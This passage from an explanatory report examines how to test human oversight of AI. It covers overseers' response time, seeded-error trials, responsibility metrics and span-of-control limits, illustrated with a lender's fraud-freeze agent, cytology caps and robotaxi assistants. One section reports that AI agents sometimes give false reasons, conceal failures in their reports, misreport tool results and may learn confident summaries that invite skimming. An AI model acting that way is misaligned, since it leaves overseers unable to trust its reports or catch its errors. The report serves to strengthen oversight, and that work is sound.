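Response time should be measured from the first sign of the error until the system stops or reverses its action. In that time, the overseer has to notice the error, work out what it means and choose what to do. The command then has to reach the system, and the system has to carry it out. The deployer can time people on the first three steps but should measure the last two on the live system, because a stop command may wait in a queue or pass through another company's servers.

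In an approval role such as the lender's, no freeze takes effect until the employee acts, so the limit comes from the queue. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, and 480 minutes divided by 300 cases leaves 1.6 minutes, or 96 seconds, for each. Suppose that timed trials show a proper check takes four minutes:

| Step | Seconds needed |
|---|---|
| Open the case and notice which payments look wrong | 40 |
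| Read the account history to understand them | 120 |
| Decide | 50 |
| Enter the decision | 20 |
| Wait for the system to confirm it | 10 |
| Total | 240 |

After 96 seconds, the employee would be less than halfway through the account history. Checking all 300 cases properly would take 20 hours, so the role fails the test however good the employee is at spotting errors. An employee who still has to clear the queue could check 120 cases properly and approve the other 180 unread, or skim all 300.

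The four minutes are an assumption, but checking one AI output often takes minutes. In simulations covered by *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

A monitoring role has a queue and a deadline for each case, so a deployer should test whether the overseer can meet the deadline under the full flow of work. Suppose the lender lets every freeze take effect after ten minutes unless the employee stops it. A four-minute check would meet that deadline if cases came one at a time, but a new case arrives every 1.6 minutes. If the employee takes them in order, the first check ends four minutes after its case arrived, the second after 6.4 minutes, the third after 8.8 and the fourth after 11.2, so every override from the fourth case of the morning onwards comes too late.

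The average time for a check can also be misleading. If checks take four minutes on average but nine for complicated accounts, the overseer will run out of time on the cases that most need a human. For hard deadlines, it is better to require that a large share of trials, such as 95%, finish in time, and to include many difficult cases in those trials.

One objection is that people don't always work through the steps in sequence. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision. An experienced fraud investigator may also recognise a bad freeze at a glance. The lender can allow for this by timing the whole process, from first sign to final effect, and using the times for separate steps only to find delays. It should also check that the quick decisions are correct.

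### How well people catch AI errors

An overseer with enough time and a working stop button may still miss an error. In an early trial reported in *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate, and asked them to judge the advice and make a diagnosis. The researchers concluded in their summary, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, that the physicians could not effectively filter out the inaccurate advice. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently.

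*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

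The AI was wrong on every case in the last block, so the physicians' accuracy of about 58% means that they often went against it. Yet most of them did not report that it had deteriorated. Correcting a single output and recognising that the whole system has failed appear to be separate abilities, and a deployer that needs both should test both. The organisation may be better placed to detect a general decline because it can see patterns across thousands of decisions. Neely reports that the researchers also suggest organisational controls.

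The trial also tested cognitive forcing, a popular remedy in which some physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. It didn't improve their performance, and in the last block they did worse than the physicians who saw the AI's answer first, at 52% compared with 65%. This is a problem for role designers, because Mitchell and colleagues recommend the technique, and Sterz and colleagues suggest it as a possible protection against being swayed by the AI. In the radiology experiment, mock jurors blamed a radiologist less if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. A procedure could therefore make an overseer look more careful without making them better at catching errors.

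This is a single small trial, and the researchers call its results initial evidence. It tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of participants were still in training, and AI systems rarely go from 90% reliable to always wrong in a single session. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the last block, which may have confused people for reasons that had little to do with trust in AI.

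Human review works much better in some other settings. According to *For the record*, it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because clinicians can compare the note with their memory of what they said, whereas the lender's employee has only what is on the screen. According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. If the agent leaves out a customer's message that she would be travelling, her payments from abroad may look like theft, and the employee will see nothing wrong in the case file.

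### Running a seeded-error trial

These results vary so much between tasks that a deployer has to measure its own catch rate rather than borrow one from the literature. In a seeded-error trial, the deployer places known errors among real cases and counts how many the overseer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors "canaries". Neely proposes such a trial as a test for any executive who reports human oversight as a control.

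The lender could begin by collecting past freezes that turned out to be wrongful and recreating the same kinds of mistakes in dummy accounts. Experienced investigators should confirm that each test freeze is wrong and that the employee's screen shows enough to reveal the error. Otherwise, the trial will count errors the employee could not have detected as the employee's failures. If many real errors are impossible to spot from the screen, the lender should report their share. The test cases must pass through the normal queue at the normal speed, without any sign that they are tests. The system must also block them, out of the employee's sight, so that a missed test error never affects a real customer.

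The share of errors needs to be realistic. If the lender placed 100 errors among 300 cases in one day, the employee would see one every few minutes and soon start looking for them. Adding five a day would keep them below 2% of cases, but reaching 100 would then take 20 working days.

The lender needs that many because small trials give imprecise estimates. If the employee catches 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 50% to 69%. If the employee catches 12 of 20, the observed rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Even with 240 caught out of 400, it runs from about 55% to 65%. These intervals assume that the errors are independent and similar to those that occur in practice, so the real uncertainty is greater.

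The pass mark should apply to the lower end of the interval. To show a catch rate of at least 80% with 100 seeded errors, the employee would have to catch at least 88, because catching 87 would leave the lower end just under 80%.

The trial must also count how many sound freezes the employee refuses, since someone who refuses every freeze will catch every error. It should also compare the final decisions with those the AI would have made alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight. The first requires the overseer only to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second requires the overseer to find the AI's errors. The third requires the human and the AI together to do better than either would alone, so the overseer must leave correct outputs untouched. The lender needs at least the second standard, because its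 agent will not indicate which freezes are mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may later use the data to evaluate employees. They also warn that it is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. For example, overseers may learn what seeded errors look like and search only for those. Before anyone takes the job, the lender can reduce both problems by testing several volunteers, reporting results for the role rather than for each person, and regularly changing the types of error. Once someone has the job, Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed seeded error with a break, a change of task or retraining.

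### Measuring how much the overseer changes

Seeded errors take weeks to collect, so a deployer may be tempted to use a figure that it can calculate from ordinary logs. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of human causal responsibility, meaning the human's unique share in determining what a human-machine system does. They base it on entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. When a machine gives an output Y and the final action is Z, their formula becomes:

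human causal responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action for someone who knows only how often each action occurs. It equals the sum of −p log₂ p over all actions, where p is each action's probability. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once that person also knows the machine's output. The score is 0 if the overseer always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the final action is unrelated to the machine's output.

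Suppose an agent recommends freezing half of the accounts it screens and leaving the other half alone. The overseer follows 98% of the recommendations of each kind, so half of the accounts end up frozen and H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14 bits, so the score is about 0.14.

Douer and Meyer used the model to study a weapon system in which a human has the final word on every engagement. They assumed that the human is rational, knows how good the machine is and wants the same outcomes as its designers. Under those assumptions, the human's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good at telling targets from non-targets. A person can have full formal authority and still contribute little. If the model leaves out time, the score is also the same whether the human must authorise each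 engagement or can only abort it. They conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading.

However, the score measures how unpredictable the overseer makes the outcome, not whether the overseer improves it. Suppose the agent is right 98% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over both kinds of recommendation. An overseer who corrects every error and changes nothing else scores 0.14, and every final decision is right. An overseer who ignores the cases and overrides 20% of the recommendations at random scores 0.72, although only about 79% of the final decisions are right, and one who tosses a coin for every account gets the maximum score of 1.

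An experiment by the same researchers shows that a high score can accompany worse decisions even when people are trying to do well. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors and judge from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of the product. The researchers used a scale called sensitivity to measure how well people and machines could tell good items from bad ones, with 0 meaning no ability.

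For half of the students, the rectangles were so alike that their own sensitivity was only 1.0. When they worked with a machine whose sensitivity was 2.3, the best strategy would have given them a causal responsibility of 12%. Their actual share was 46%, mostly because they overestimated their own ability. Together, the students and the machine had a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the machine's alone, so the students would have done better by relying only on its light.

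The lender's employee sees only the freezes that the agent proposes, so Y is the same in every case and provides no information about Z. The formula therefore gives a score of 1 as soon as the employee refuses a single freeze. To get a meaningful score, the lender would have to include the accounts that the agent decided to leave alone. The score also doesn't reflect how much each decision matters. An overseer who steps in once in 10,000 cases would score close to 0 even if that one override prevented a disaster.

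The measure is still useful as a prompt for investigation. A score near 0 means that the overseer hardly ever changes anything, and the deployer should find out whether the AI makes few errors or the overseer misses them. Only a comparison with correct answers can settle that, so the score cannot replace a seeded-error trial. The score should never become a target, because the easiest way to raise it is to override at random.

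### Why AI agents are harder to oversee

An agent that takes many steps gives the overseer much more to check than a single recommendation does. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects, the instructions it gives them and its exchanges with other components. This material is long, dense and produced quickly, and some of it may change or disappear before anyone reads it. The overseer may be unable in practice to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool.

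The information an overseer reads may also be false. Agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal a failure. They may make up a tool or misreport what a real one returned, and later steps then build on the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who trusted an agent to follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

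A seeded-error trial for an agent should therefore include errors in the process as well as the result. The lender could give its employee a case in which the agent wrote in its summary that the customer did not answer a security call, but the log contains no call to her. An employee who reads only the summary will miss the error. If opening the log takes three minutes, the lender also has to reconsider its time budget.

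The trial should also cover what the overseer does before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who use software agents do four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, monitoring it while it runs, and reviewing the result afterwards. If a role depends mainly on setting limits, the trial should test whether the overseer can write a rule that keeps the agent from doing harm.

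Stopping an agent needs its own test. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the overseer halt them "in a safe state", but an agent stopped halfway through a task may not be in one. For example, it may have frozen a customer's current account and cancelled her card before sending the message that explains how to object. The lender should interrupt test cases at different points and check what state the agent leaves them in.

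Passing a test once is not enough, because overseers may get worse the longer they do the job. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the skills they need to take over from it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers often train and evaluate systems on users' approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

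They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. That difference is real, but some of their evidence for a decline comes from users' own reports and early studies of tasks such as essay writing, so we don't know how quickly a trained overseer's performance would fall. A deployer can find out by repeating the trial. Langer and colleagues say it is unclear how often to do this, and mention updates to the AI and changes of personnel as possible times. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs between trials, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or overseers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

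### What to do when a role fails

The lender's employee has too little time to detect errors and stop them, which is enough for the role to fail the test. The lender can redesign the role, add a safe default, narrow the AI's task or stop calling the employee an overseer, but it cannot fix the problem by telling the employee to be more careful.

A redesign should start with the part of the test that failed. Reading the account history takes half of the four minutes, so a better summary might help if the employee can trust it. Software could check facts that need no judgement, such as whether the customer has reported her card stolen. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if there are several, a human chooses among them.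 This made the joint decisions more accurate for some tasks. But the lender would have to shorten the check by 60%, to 1.6 minutes. A better screen alone may not save that much time, so the lender would probably also need to give each person fewer cases. It has to repeat the test after any change, because the heart-sound trial shows that a plausible improvement can make no difference or do harm.

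A safe default determines what happens when the overseer does not act in time. In an approval role, no account is frozen until the overseer approves it, so a thief may empty the account while the case waits in the queue. If every freeze takes effect automatically, some honest customers can't pay their rent. The lender might instead hold only the suspicious payment and release it after a few hours unless somebody confirms the suspicion. This makes a late decision less harmful and gives the employee more time. It works only for payments that can wait, so the lender would need to treat rent and wages differently.

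Narrowing the AI's task means letting the agent act only where errors are rare, easy to spot or easy to undo. For instance, it could propose freezes only when a customer has reported a theft, and pass everything else to investigators who decide without a recommendation. The lender could also set rules and escalation conditions in advance, as Baum and colleagues propose. They identify four places where this can go wrong: the lender might write a bad rule (specification), the system might misinterpret a good one (translation), the agent might break it (compliance), or nobody might notice the breach in the logs (inspection). The lender would still need to test for each of these failures.

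If none of these changes is feasible, the lender should stop calling the employee an overseer. The decisions are then automated in practice, and the lender has to show that the agent is good enough to work without anyone checking each case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar proposal by a scholar named Price. He wants developers to evaluate medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once a product is on the market. Faas and colleagues also question whether the law should require a human who adds little, since accuracy in their experiment improved only when the AI left people a single option.

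Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee any system that counts as high-risk. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. A deployer subject to these rules has to make the oversight role work or not use the system. Either option may be expensive, and *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that oversight can undermine the main attraction of an agent, which is that it works on its own. The cost of effective oversight is part of the true cost of the system, even if the deployer finds it too expensive, and appointing a nominal overseer would only hide that cost.

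Where the law allows full automation, dropping the title stops customers and managers from believing that a person checked each freeze, and the lender can move the employee to work that passes the test. For example, she could answer calls from customers whose accounts the agent has frozen, with enough time to hear their side and the power to unfreeze the account during the call.

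## Setting how much one overseer supervises

The lender's employee fails the test mainly because she has to check 300 freezes a day, so the lender has to work out how many she could check properly. Her span of control is the number of systems or cases she handles at once or in a working day. The lender can calculate a limit from how long each case takes her and how much of the day she can spend on cases.

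### A daily limit for the lender

For cases that arrive one at a time, the calculation is short:

cases per day = share of the day available for review × minutes in the day ÷ minutes per case

If the lender sets aside a quarter of the eight-hour day for breaks, training and unusually difficult cases, each employee has 360 minutes left for reviews. Assuming a proper check takes four minutes, one employee can review 90 cases. The lender would therefore need four employees to cover all 300 freezes, with each reviewing 75.

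Setting aside a quarter of the day is a modest allowance. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. With a 70% cap on busy time, the lender's limit would be 84 cases.

Spare time also keeps the queue short. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and vary a lot in length, the average wait before a review begins is:

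minutes per case × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time at her desk that she spends on cases. If u is 75%, a four-minute case waits 12 minutes on average. At 90% it waits 36 minutes, and at 95% it waits 76, which is long enough for a thief to empty an account. Breaks don't shorten the wait, because nobody reviews cases during them. If the reviewer spends an hour of the day on breaks and training, she has 420 minutes at her desk. With 90 cases she is busy for 360 of them, or 86%, and the average wait is 24 minutes. The lender may therefore want a limit below 90 cases, or a safe default for cases that wait too long.

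The calculation gives only an upper limit. An employee who has time for 90 checks a day may no longer be catching errors by the ninetieth, so the lender should run its seeded-error trial at the workload it intends to set.

### Fan-out: several systems at once

A daily number of cases doesn't describe the work of someone who looks after several systems that all run at the same time. Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can handle "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to deal with the system and bring its performance back up. The formula is:

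fan-out = NT / IT + 1

While one system runs alone for NT, the overseer has time to deal with NT/IT others. Adding the original system gives NT/IT + 1. If each system can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one overseer can supervise 9/1 + 1 = 10 systems.

At that number the overseer is busy for every minute of every cycle, and the systems have to ask for help in perfect rotation. Real systems sometimes need help at the same moment, and overseers don't always notice at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT), which is how long a system that needs attention goes without it:

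fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With a two-minute wait, the same overseer can handle 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4 systems. To get back to ten without shortening the wait, the developer would have to triple the systems' neglect time to 27 minutes. Cutting the wait to 30 seconds would let the overseer handle seven. Better alarms may therefore increase an overseer's span with less effort than a better AI would.

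Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment where 12 participants each supervised four simulated military drones. Participants had to keep the drones on schedule and change their plans when something unexpected happened. There were seven unexpected events in one half-hour session and 13 in the other. The drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the participant was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the participant had not realised that anything was wrong. Failures to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

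Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The reduction was still 36% with the most automated version, in which participants monitored drones that armed and fired by themselves unless a participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version warned participants about busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. Some of them became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones that needed help immediately.

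These percentages are rough because each version of the software had only three participants. The formula also counts waiting as if it used up the overseer's time. In the example with four systems, the overseer interacts with them for only four minutes in every twelve. Waiting time also depends on the number of systems, because fewer systems create fewer queues. A deployer should measure it at the number of systems it plans to assign, then repeat the calculation if the formula gives a very different number. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper bound rather than a prediction.

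### Neglect time depends on the overseer too

Olsen and Goodrich noticed that people who do not trust a robot step in much sooner than they need to. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a new model, which splits neglect time into the time a robot can actually operate by itself and the time the human estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the number a person achieves falls further below that limit as their estimate becomes less accurate. In the paper's study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate.

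Suppose an AI can work alone for nine minutes, but a nervous overseer looks at it after four. If each look takes one minute, the simple formula gives her a span of five instead of ten. An overconfident overseer who leaves it for 20 minutes may appear to manage 21 systems, but each spends 11 minutes below the acceptable level. Teaching overseers when the AI tends to fail could help in both cases.

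In his dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) tested the model in three experiments and extended it to people who direct robots in groups. Supervising many robots requires grouping them, but he found that grouping makes it harder for the operator to see what each robot is doing and to direct it individually. An overseer who must answer for each robot's actions may not be able to accept that loss of visibility and control.

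### Applying fan-out to AI agents

These experiments used robots and simulated aircraft, so someone deploying software agents can use the method but not the numbers. Suppose the lender gives an employee several agents, each investigating one suspicious account. An agent can work for 18 minutes before it needs a check, and reading its log takes four minutes. That gives 18/4 + 1 = 5.5, rounded down to five agents.

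The employee also has to remember what each case was about. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation and count it as part of the interaction, but they couldn't measure it, because mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood the new problem. If it takes two minutes, the interaction lasts six minutes and the number of agents falls to 18/6 + 1 = 4. If each agent also waits an average of three minutes for the employee, the number falls to 18/9 + 1 = 3. Reorientation probably matters more for agents than for drones, since four fraud investigations may have less in common than four drones on one mission.

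Neglect time is the hardest of these quantities to measure for an agent. An agent that has misread a bank statement may carry on and write a confident report, so its failure is harder to notice than that of a robot that has stopped moving. The lender would have to run agents on test cases with known answers and record when each made its first serious mistake. It should not use the average, because if agents usually work well for 18 minutes but one in ten goes wrong within five, a check after 18 minutes will come too late for that one. Irreversible steps need approval however reliable the agent is, so their neglect time is zero.

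The formula also assumes that the systems are independent. Agents built on the same model may share a flaw, and a change in the format of the bank's records could cause errors in all of them in the same hour. The overseer would then face every problem at once, although the lender calculated the span for one problem at a time.

Because of these uncertainties, the lender should treat the calculated number as a starting point for a trial. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. This could mislead the lender if it measured only output, because five agents may close more cases than three while the employee misses more of their errors. The lender should instead repeat the seeded-error trial with two agents, then three, then four, and choose the largest number with which the employee still reaches the pass mark. There is some reason to choose an even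 smaller number, because *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, reports evidence from a simulation of teams sharing a set of robots that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

### The American cap on reading cervical smears

For decades, US law has limited how many slides of cervical cells one laboratory screener may check for signs of cancer. Most slides are normal, so a tired screener can easily miss the rare one that is not. In the 1980s, some American laboratories paid screeners by the case or expected them to check more than 200 slides a day (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). A 1987 newspaper exposé helped bring about the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and the workload limit became a central part of the new rules.

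A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and slides from every laboratory where the person works count towards the total. Anyone who screens for less than eight hours has a proportionally lower limit, such as 50 slides in four hours. Laboratories must keep records of both slides and hours. Robert Bredt, an inspector quoted by Paxton, points out that a laboratory with a single slide a year could break the rule by screening it in four minutes, because the limit works out to 4.8 minutes per slide (480 minutes divided by 100 slides).

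The regulation sets 100 slides a day as an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. The technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, must set a separate limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. To do so, the laboratory re-examines 10% of the slides that the screener called negative and compares the screener's findings on abnormal slides with the supervisor's. When a screener goes over the limit, the laboratory must rescreen every slide from that day.

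The rule became more complicated when machines began to help with screening. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a device that scans a slide and shows the screener the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If those areas look normal, the screener can report the slide as negative without examining the rest. If anything looks wrong, the screener must examine the whole slide. The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with this device, and 170 with a competitor's device that it approved in 2008.

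Both figures came from the manufacturers' workload studies, which, according to Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, recorded how many slides screeners reviewed and how many hours they worked but not how long each slide took. Neither figure told laboratories how to count a slide that needed both a partial and a full review. Some inspectors counted one way and some another. In July 2010 the FDA settled the matter by giving each kind of review a weight, and applied the old cap of 100 to the weighted total. A day's work might then look like this:

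| Kind of review | Slides | Weight | Units | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected areas only | 120 | 0.5 | 60 | 288 |
| Whole slide only | 5 | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| Selected areas, then whole slide | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 144 |
| Total | 145 | | 95 | 456 |

The screener is five units below the cap and has 24 minutes left of an eight-hour day. Under a limit of 200 slides, the laboratory could have assigned her another 55. With the same mix of reviews, 200 slides would come to 131 units and take about ten and a half hours. She could finish 200 slides in eight hours only if the machine showed her nothing suspicious, so that no slide needed a full review.

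The weights are imperfect too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention timed 102 screeners, and Gutierrez reports that the median time for a full review was close to the 4.8 minutes that the cap implies. The cap therefore allows enough time for a typical slide but no extra time for slow ones. Using the 75th percentile time could have meant changing the cap. The cap also leaves no time for breaks, unless the laboratory counts only the hours spent at the microscope. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist quoted by Paxton, estimates that full-time screeners can screen for at most 6.5 or seven hours a day, which would limit them to 81 or 87 slides.

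Gutierrez, who worked at the FDA, proposed that the device calculate weights for each screener. Everyone would start with the median times, and the device would update them from the person's speed over the previous two to four weeks. This would help careful, slow screeners, whose slides would count for more. But a screener who rushed would get lower weights and so a higher limit, unless the laboratory also checked accuracy. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from the timing study, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

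States can set stricter limits. California's was 80 slides a day when Paxton wrote. New York also limits screeners to 80 cervical slides. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the figure to 100 over eight hours of examining slides. The state would keep its rule that laboratories reassess screeners every three months, rather than six, during their first year with a semi-automated device. More frequent reassessment is a sensible precaution for any overseer who starts working with a new AI system.

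The lender could weight its cases the same way. If an obviously sound freeze takes two minutes to review, an ordinary one takes four minutes, and one that requires a call to the customer takes 12 minutes, they would count as 0.5, 1 and 3 units. The employee's limit of 90 units would allow, for example, 60 easy cases, 45 ordinary ones and five calls, which would take 360 minutes in total. She would no longer have to choose between calling a customer and meeting her quota.

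### Robotaxi assistants and why ratios say little

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote assistants, who help when a car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. Each assistant can cover that many because the job is to answer requests from the cars, not to watch them, which no one could do for 43 cars at once. After answering a request, the assistant returns to a pool to wait for the next one.

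The ratio alone doesn't show whether 70 assistants are enough. Suppose that all 3,000 cars are on the road and that each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time. Seventy assistants have 4,200 minutes between them in an hour. How busy they are depends on how often the cars ask:

| Requests per car per hour | Minutes of work per hour | Share of assistants' time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 7% |
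| 1 | 1,500 | 36% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 71% |
| 4 | 6,000 | 143% |

The assistants would have almost nothing to do at one request every five hours, and they couldn't keep up at four an hour. These rates are invented, because the companies keep the real ones secret. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

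Markey's office published the companies' letters in a single file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. In its letter, Waymo treats both the ratio of assistants to cars and the request rate as confidential. It argues that the raw number of requests is immaterial because the cars resolve a vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. That is a fair point about how well the cars drive, but the company could publish how many requests the assistants answer and how long each one takes, so that others can judge their workload.

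The companies were more willing to discuss network delay, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no research or federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance.

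For assistants who only give advice, the network is a small part of the total delay. A car going 30 miles an hour covers about four metres during a network delay of 300 milliseconds, and 67 metres if the assistant needs five seconds to look at the scene and respond. An on-call human therefore can't help the car avoid a collision, and the companies say the car handles those situations by itself. They also say it will reject dangerous advice, though federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

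Average workloads also don't show emergencies, when many cars need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis prepared for California's legislature. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. If 1,593 requests reached 70 assistants at the same time, each assistant would have about 23. The last car would wait around 11 minutes if each request took 30 seconds, and nearly two hours if each took five minutes.

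A company can plan to run fewer systems when its overseers are overloaded. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload in real time and, if necessary, brings in more assistants, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The lender could similarly have the agent propose fewer freezes once the queue passes a certain length, but it would first need to decide what happens to the suspicious payments that nobody will review.

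### Attempts to fix a ratio by law

California legislators considered a fixed ratio. An early version of Senate Bill 1246, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three driverless passenger vehicles at all times. A later version required one for every five. With 3,000 cars on the road, the later ratio would require at least 600 people on duty instead of 70.

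The Assembly Committee on Transportation discussed the proposed ratio alongside research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can best supervise between five and seven automated vehicles. Supervisors made their best decisions with five vehicles and could cope with brief surges of up to nine. Because these supervisors watched vehicles continuously, the result supports a limit of about five for a monitoring role but is weak evidence about assistants who wait for requests. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* similarly objected that the bill placed the same requirements on remote drivers and remote assistants, whose tasks are very different.

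The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), summarizes the bill and mentions no staffing ratio. It lists duties such as sending a technician when emergency officials ask for one, tracking response times and reporting them to the state every quarter. Separate California rules already require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. China also had a ratio, roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, but Human Progress reports that regulators have since loosened it.

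Response times are a better basis than ratios for regulating on-call roles. They show whether help arrives in time, and a company whose cars rarely need help can employ fewer people. They have to cover the worst hours as well as the average, because the blackout would hardly affect an annual figure. A regulator that looked only at speed would encourage assistants to approve whatever the car suggests without checking it. For monitoring roles a ratio makes more sense, since the overseer has to pay attention to every system even when nothing happens.

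### Objections to caps

Critics of the smear-reading cap call it arbitrary, with some justification. Gutierrez describes it as the product of expert consensus, and Moriarty says the numbers were chosen without scientific backing. Some laboratory directors think 100 slides are too many for anybody, while others think certain screeners work better above the limit because they get into a rhythm. Moriarty proposes starting from accuracy instead. Studies have found that screeners miss more abnormal slides as their workload rises, so a laboratory should decide what share it wants to catch and then find the workload at which screeners achieve it. If the laboratory wants to catch 95% and screeners do so only at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40.

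The lender can do this with its seeded-error trial. A legislature can't run a trial in every workplace, so it has reason to set a crude maximum and require each employer to find a lower limit where necessary. An inspector can check compliance with a crude maximum using a calculator. Bredt does this, and says that no laboratory had noticed a breach before he found it. This is partly because the recording forms show the number of slides but leave somebody to work out whether the hours were sufficient. An employer that sets a cap should have its software count cases and hours and stop assigning work at the limit.

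The individual limit, the second half of the American rule, seems to work less well. Bredt estimates that laboratories set 95% to 99% of screeners at the maximum. It is unlikely that nearly all of them can read exactly 100 slides accurately, so the maximum has probably become the default, despite the ban on using it as a target. Moriarty also worries that laboratories may treat workload limits as quotas, or "something to shoot for". She recalls rumours that when the first device came out, some employers told screeners they could not leave until they had finished 200 slides.

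Weights can make this worse when an employer rewards screeners for the number of slides they finish. A screener who never sends a slide for full review can get through 200 in a day, while one who sends every slide gets through 66. Some of Bredt's colleagues complain that the 1.5 count penalises screeners for finding abnormalities. The count does give them time to look properly, so the fault lies with any employer that pays or praises people for volume. The lender shouldn't set a minimum number of cases or publish rankings of how many each employee closes. Speed can become a target in on-call roles as well. Waymo says in its letter that it measures assistants by both correctness and handling time, and a company that does this has to make sure that assistants don't sacrifice correctness for speed.

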